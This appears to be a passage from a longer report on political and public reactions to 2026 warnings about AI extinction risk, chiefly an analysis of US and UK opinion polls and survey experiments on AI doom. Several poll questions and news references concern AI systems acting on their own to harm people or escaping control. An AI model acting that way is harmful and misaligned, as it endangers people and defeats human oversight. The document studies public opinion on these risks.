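Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who in 2025 had invited Altman to condemn European-style approval rules, called the risk "scary as hell." Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers," according to Axios. Lichtenberg describes Sanders's plan as legislation to pause AI development. These are different policies, since a ban on superintelligence could leave companies free to keep improving weaker systems.

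In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on AI and cited Hubinger's statement, according to the radio station Gaydio. A Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. The government said only that it would continue to test advanced models and work with companies, including Anthropic.

That answer was a little awkward because Anthropic had just disclosed that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute therefore hadn't tested it. Computertrends mentions a possible explanation, that the American government had pressed companies not to give models to foreign states, but says nobody had confirmed it. Whatever the reason, the institute depended on companies' goodwill, as it had since 2023.

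While visiting Ireland, President Trump rejected the idea of pacing, saying it would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*). Three days later, Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed. Alberto, however, reports that Altman responded indirectly by holding out the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize.

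The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* was just as hostile, but for the opposite reason, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Hinton had told the BBC days earlier that countries would eventually cooperate, since none of them wants AI to replace people, and that the question was whether they would act in time. Trump and the *Global Times* may both have meant what they said, because a country that slows down loses ground if its rival only pretends to slow down. An agreement would therefore need a way for each country to check what the other's companies are training.

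## What does the public believe, and did the warnings change it?

Between about a quarter and about three quarters of Americans say they fear that AI will wipe out humanity, depending on how the question is worded. Experiments show that reading or hearing a warning can raise this fear, but polls show little sign that the 2023 warnings raised it for long. Few people name AI among the issues that matter most to them.

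### Two questions that pollsters have repeated

To measure a change in opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question more than once. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, because most surveys cover a single moment. Two American series are long enough to be useful here.

Pew Research Center, a non-profit in Washington, asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It had risen to 52% by early August 2023 and has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

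Nearly all of the rise in concern took place in under eight months. Those months included the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. Pew didn't poll in between, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Pew's question also didn't mention extinction, so the people counted as "more concerned" could include both teachers tired of marking essays written by a chatbot and people who expect AI to kill them.

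Young adults are an exception to the flat trend. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years, but concern among those under 30 kept rising and reached a majority (55%) for the first time in June 2026.

The second series, unlike the first, is about extinction. Since April 2023 the polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines results from YouGov (2023) with those from later rounds, including the lowest result, which MarketingProfs reported.

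| Date | People in the poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 2024 | – | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The extinction statement and most of its coverage came out between the second and third polls. The November figure was three points lower than the April one, and it fell another seven points over the next year, which suggests that the statement did not frighten the public for long. Pew's measure of general concern stayed level over the same period, so people remained uneasy about AI while fewer worried about extinction.

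But YouGov first asked the question five days after newspapers reported the pause letter. The 46% may already have been a peak that the letter caused, in which case the later fall would be a return to normal. Nobody asked this question before the letter, so we don't know.

The rise in 2025 is also hard to attribute to a warning. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose from 37% in March to 43% in June, only just outside the polls' margins of error, and no warning that spring was as prominent as those of 2023. But people were turning against AI in general. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% by June.

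By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI causing human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them would by itself add about five points to the national figure.

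Other polls from that month found similar results. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The year before, the parties had been nearly equal on Pew's question, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

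One explanation is that voters follow politicians they trust, and President Trump had called the case for slowing AI a conspiracy. But two readings three years apart can't show whether the gap on extinction opened before or after he said so.

### What the wording does

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation had put extinction in the headlines, several pollsters asked about AI within a few weeks of one another. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for the Politico poll on 13–15 September and asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate.

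Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

Two other polls from those weeks sound similar but asked about harm more broadly, not extinction specifically. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that companies had not gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society". That phrase could mean unemployment or a wave of fraud. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which could fall far short of killing everyone.

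Some earlier polls had already found majorities who thought AI could threaten or destroy humanity. In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a short item from a Florida radio station, reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and 53% thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. But in the early summer of 2026, The Argument, an American political magazine, found that 27% of 3,008 voters thought extinction by AI likely.

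| Date | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | YouGov | Could AI someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race? | Yes: 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| November 2023 | YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | At least somewhat: 43% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Likely: 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | How likely is extinction by AI? | Likely: 27% of voters |
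| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico and Public First | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | At least moderate: 63%. At least significant: 37% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | At least somewhat: 73% |

Someone could use this table to claim that fear rose, fell or stayed the same, depending on which figures they compared. Between October 2025 and September 2026, it rose by ten points if we compare 53% with the share who saw at least a moderate risk, but fell by 16 points if we compare 53% with the share who saw at least a significant risk. Comparing the August 2023 poll with Quinnipiac's shows no change in three years.

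These comparisons are unsound because the questions use different thresholds. "Could someday" and "could potentially" require only that something be possible, so a person who puts the risk at 1% can truthfully say yes. "Likely" should mean more than 50%. A "moderate risk" has no fixed meaning, and some people would call even a 5% chance of human extinction significant. Whether people say they are "concerned" depends on how probable they think the event is, how bad they think it would be, and how much they worry in general.

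Half as many people called AI doom likely in the summer of 2026 as in October 2025, and the format of the questions is a more likely reason than the population polled. The Argument polled voters and most of the others polled all adults, which matters a little but can't explain so large a difference.

The October 2025 poll also shows how loosely people hold these views. In it, 61% said it was likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Since 53% and 61% add up to 114%, at least 14% of the sample must have given both answers. The two answers are consistent if these respondents were thinking of people misusing AI, or of an unintelligent machine in charge of nuclear missiles. They may also have just found each statement plausible when they read it. Either way, respondents did not always mean by "AI will destroy humanity" what Bostrom or Yudkowsky mean by it.

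YouGov ran a second, more careful poll in April 2023, after readers complained that its first had used leading questions. Just before the extinction question, the first poll had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and quoted the pause letter's "profound risks to society and humanity". The second poll asked first about human extinction from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and moved the pause question to the end. It also let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and one in ten did. Concern was 46% in both polls, so the order of the questions had not produced the result.

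However, some answers in the same poll were inconsistent. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% were concerned. When it named nuclear weapons, 66% were. Anybody who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end, so at least 23% of the sample changed their answer when the question named a specific threat. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though that category includes both nuclear weapons and AI. People apparently report less concern when a question is vague, so naming AI in a question may also raise the level of concern a poll finds.

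### Where extinction ranks

When a poll asks about concern, people can say they are worried about every threat listed. In the April 2023 poll, AI came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction at 46%, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. The alien result suggests that some people will express concern about nearly anything on a list, so 25% is a more useful baseline for AI's 46% than zero.

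The number falls further when people have to choose among threats. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans that August to pick up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", against 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. AI came fifth again. Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Both figures can be accurate, since a person may be concerned about AI and still think three other causes are more likely.

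Salience, or how much people have an issue in mind, is lower still. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Even if all of that 6% expected extinction, fewer than a quarter of the people who expected it ranked AI in their top two. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 6% were presumably thinking about jobs. It is strange for people to think AI will probably cause extinction and still rank two other issues above it.

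People who say they fear extinction from AI may still rank it low for several reasons. Some may not mean what they tell pollsters. Others may expect it only in the distant future, like the sceptical forecasters who saw serious danger from AI only over the next thousand years. Many may feel that they can do nothing about it. Two thirds of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, yet most of them don't campaign for disarmament, so a low ranking doesn't prove that the fear is fake.

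Polls that ask about other harms from AI usually find more concern about those than about extinction. In June 2026, Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two fears, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. The CBS poll found the same order in the month of the resignation, when heavy news coverage of machines escaping control should have made people most likely to choose that fear.

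The misuse answer can also reflect a fear of extinction, though. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a plague would choose "humans" but could expect everyone to die.

There is less evidence about what people do, but concern about AI was not associated with avoiding it. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age probably explains part of this difference, because adults under 30 used the tools more and were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned (60% against 30%). By August 2025, about a third of Americans used AI for personal reasons at least once a week.

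People also say they support restrictions. In the Politico poll, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted to stop work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted only to slow it down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The answers might be different if pollsters asked whether people would accept a slower economy or a smaller pension in return.

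AI may not stay a low priority for voters. In a conversation about The Argument's poll, the magazine's director of political data compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that for AI, the equivalent event would be a crisis. If they are right, today's polls are a poor guide to how voters would react after an AI disaster that killed many people.

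### Outside the United States

Most of the repeated survey questions are American, and researchers elsewhere have more often asked about AI in general. In Britain, a week of warnings in September 2026 prompted YouGov to look at its own figures. The title of the resulting piece, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, refers to AI's impact as a whole, not to extinction.

Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios drawn from a list of 71, which included "AI considers humans as a threat". Overall, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. The technology leaders who warn of extinction are not typical of people who know the subject. The German public would be less worried if it took its opinions directly from experts like these.

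Attitudes also differ between countries. Brauner and colleagues describe a survey by Kelley and others, published in 2021, of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. People in richer countries mostly expressed worry or described AI as futuristic, while those in developing countries were more enthusiastic. South Koreans stood out for stressing its usefulness. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how the warnings affected opinion, but it suggests that the American figures in this section would be poor estimates for India or Nigeria.

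### Do warnings change people's minds?

A poll taken after a warning can't isolate the warning's effect, because people hear about many other things at the same time, but the polls of September 2026 are weak evidence that the effect was small. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, a very large audience even if some were exaggerating. Yet the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36% in August to 39%, within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

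Neither of those questions mentions extinction, so people may have become more worried about it without changing their view of AI at work or at school. To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers need to show it to some people and not to others.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to search the data afterwards for a result they like.

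Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity. Others read about harms that AI causes now, such as bias and misinformation, and others about its benefits. Because participants were assigned to these groups at random, the groups should have been alike at the start, and any later difference in their concerns should be due to the headlines.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, so warnings can work, at least for a few minutes. But people in all the groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, which fits the polls on jobs and misuse.

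Gebru and others have charged that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test whether this is true of readers. People who saw the catastrophe headlines became more worried about extinction, but they were no less worried than the other participants about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

With so many participants, a large crowding-out effect would have shown up. The YouGov series is consistent with the experiment. Between March and June 2025, when concern about extinction rose by six points, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes (fake video and audio) rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about growing dependent on technology rose from 45% to 50%. If one fear displaced another, we would expect some of these numbers to fall as others rose.

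The main claim, that warnings about extinction make the public forget present harms, looks wrong. But Gebru and her colleagues were concerned about regulators as much as readers. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition, and newspapers have limited front-page space. The claim about regulators is still open because no survey experiment can show how a government divides its time.

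The experiment also measured people's responses right after they read the headlines, so it can't show whether the extra worry lasted a week. It can't show the effect of months of such headlines either, which might make people more frightened or lead them to stop paying attention. The fall in YouGov's series after 2023 would fit people having stopped paying attention.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to Harvard to hear Nate Soares argue for an hour that superintelligence would kill everyone. The organisers gave them the same short survey before and after the talk; 129 people completed the first and 113 the second. Soares and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who chaired the event, reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

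Soares talked for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, such as the argument that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the chance of extinction, or of similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded.

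Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, calculated from the middle of each answer range. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change because the ranges were wide and the median happened to cross a boundary. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

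People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People also became more confident, and those who raised their estimates tended to be the ones whose confidence grew.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the overall pattern is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way, so chance is a poor explanation. But this figure doesn't show that the arguments caused the shift. Someone who has just spent an hour with a friendly speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and that would produce the same figure. There was no second audience that heard a different talk for comparison.

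The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed with the extinction statement before the event began. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The people most likely to reject Soares's argument probably didn't come. Of those who did, 40 answered the first survey but can't be matched to a second, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the surveys overstate the rise.

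The result is still a little surprising because the audience was already worried at the start, and people who begin at 50% have less room to move up than people who begin at 5%. A version of this study that invited random members of the public, and gave half of them a talk on another subject, could show whether an hour of argument changes the public's views, which Field's small experiment with AI researchers can't do.

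### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Much of the argument about technology leaders assumes that people listen to them because of who they are. YouGov's second poll of April 2023 came closest to testing this. It randomly split respondents into three groups and asked them about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The first group was asked only whether they supported the pause. The second was also told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for it, and read quotes describing the signatories' fears. The third was given the same information along with replies from the letter's critics.

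Support was 57% with the plain question, 61% when YouGov cited the technology leaders, and 60% when it cited both sides. With about 330 people in each group, the four-point difference between the first two results could easily be due to chance. Mentioning the leaders might have changed support by anything from a slight drop to a rise of about eleven points, so an effect large enough to matter is still possible.

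It doesn't isolate the effect of the speaker either, since the longer versions added the leaders and their fears in the same sentence. Most respondents had probably heard about the letter already, because it had been in the news for more than a week. Timing or context seems to have mattered at least as much as the wording. YouGov's first poll, taken just after the letter came out, used the same sentence about technology leaders and found 69% in favour, eight points more than the second poll.

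To measure the speaker's influence, researchers would have to show people the same warning about extinction and change only the name under it. Good choices would be the head of an AI company, an academic such as Bengio, and a politician from each party, along with an unsigned version. Given how far liberals and conservatives have moved apart, a politician's name might affect people more than a scientist's.

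### Distrusted, but believed

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 3% said they had a lot of trust in them, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. We might expect people trusted this little to persuade nobody.

But the Politico poll of the same month asked specifically about the warnings. About half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% said the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important. Since only 24% trust the leaders, and about 50% think their warnings are sincere, roughly a quarter of the public must hold both that these people are untrustworthy and that they mean what they say about extinction. (This combines two polls, so it is approximate.)

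That combination is sensible. We trust a car dealer less than a mechanic, but we tend to listen if the dealer says the brakes on a car he is selling may fail, because he seems to be speaking against his interest. A minority of people think the warnings are advertising, and so don't see them as against the speaker's interest. People can also believe that a speaker is sincere without believing that he is right, as Pinker's praise for Alexander's integrity shows.

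Distrust may even make a warning more frightening. When people trust an engineer who says a machine is dangerous, they can hope he will handle it carefully. Three quarters of the public don't trust the people who are both building AI and warning about it, so most people have less reason for that hope.

The same distrust makes it hard for company heads to reassure the public. Zuckerberg's argument that companies already have good reasons to make AI safe depends on a kind of trust that most Americans say they don't have. Distrust also limits what leaders who warn about AI can get people to support. They may persuade the public that superintelligence is dangerous, but probably not that the companies should be left to deal with it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed the technology down.
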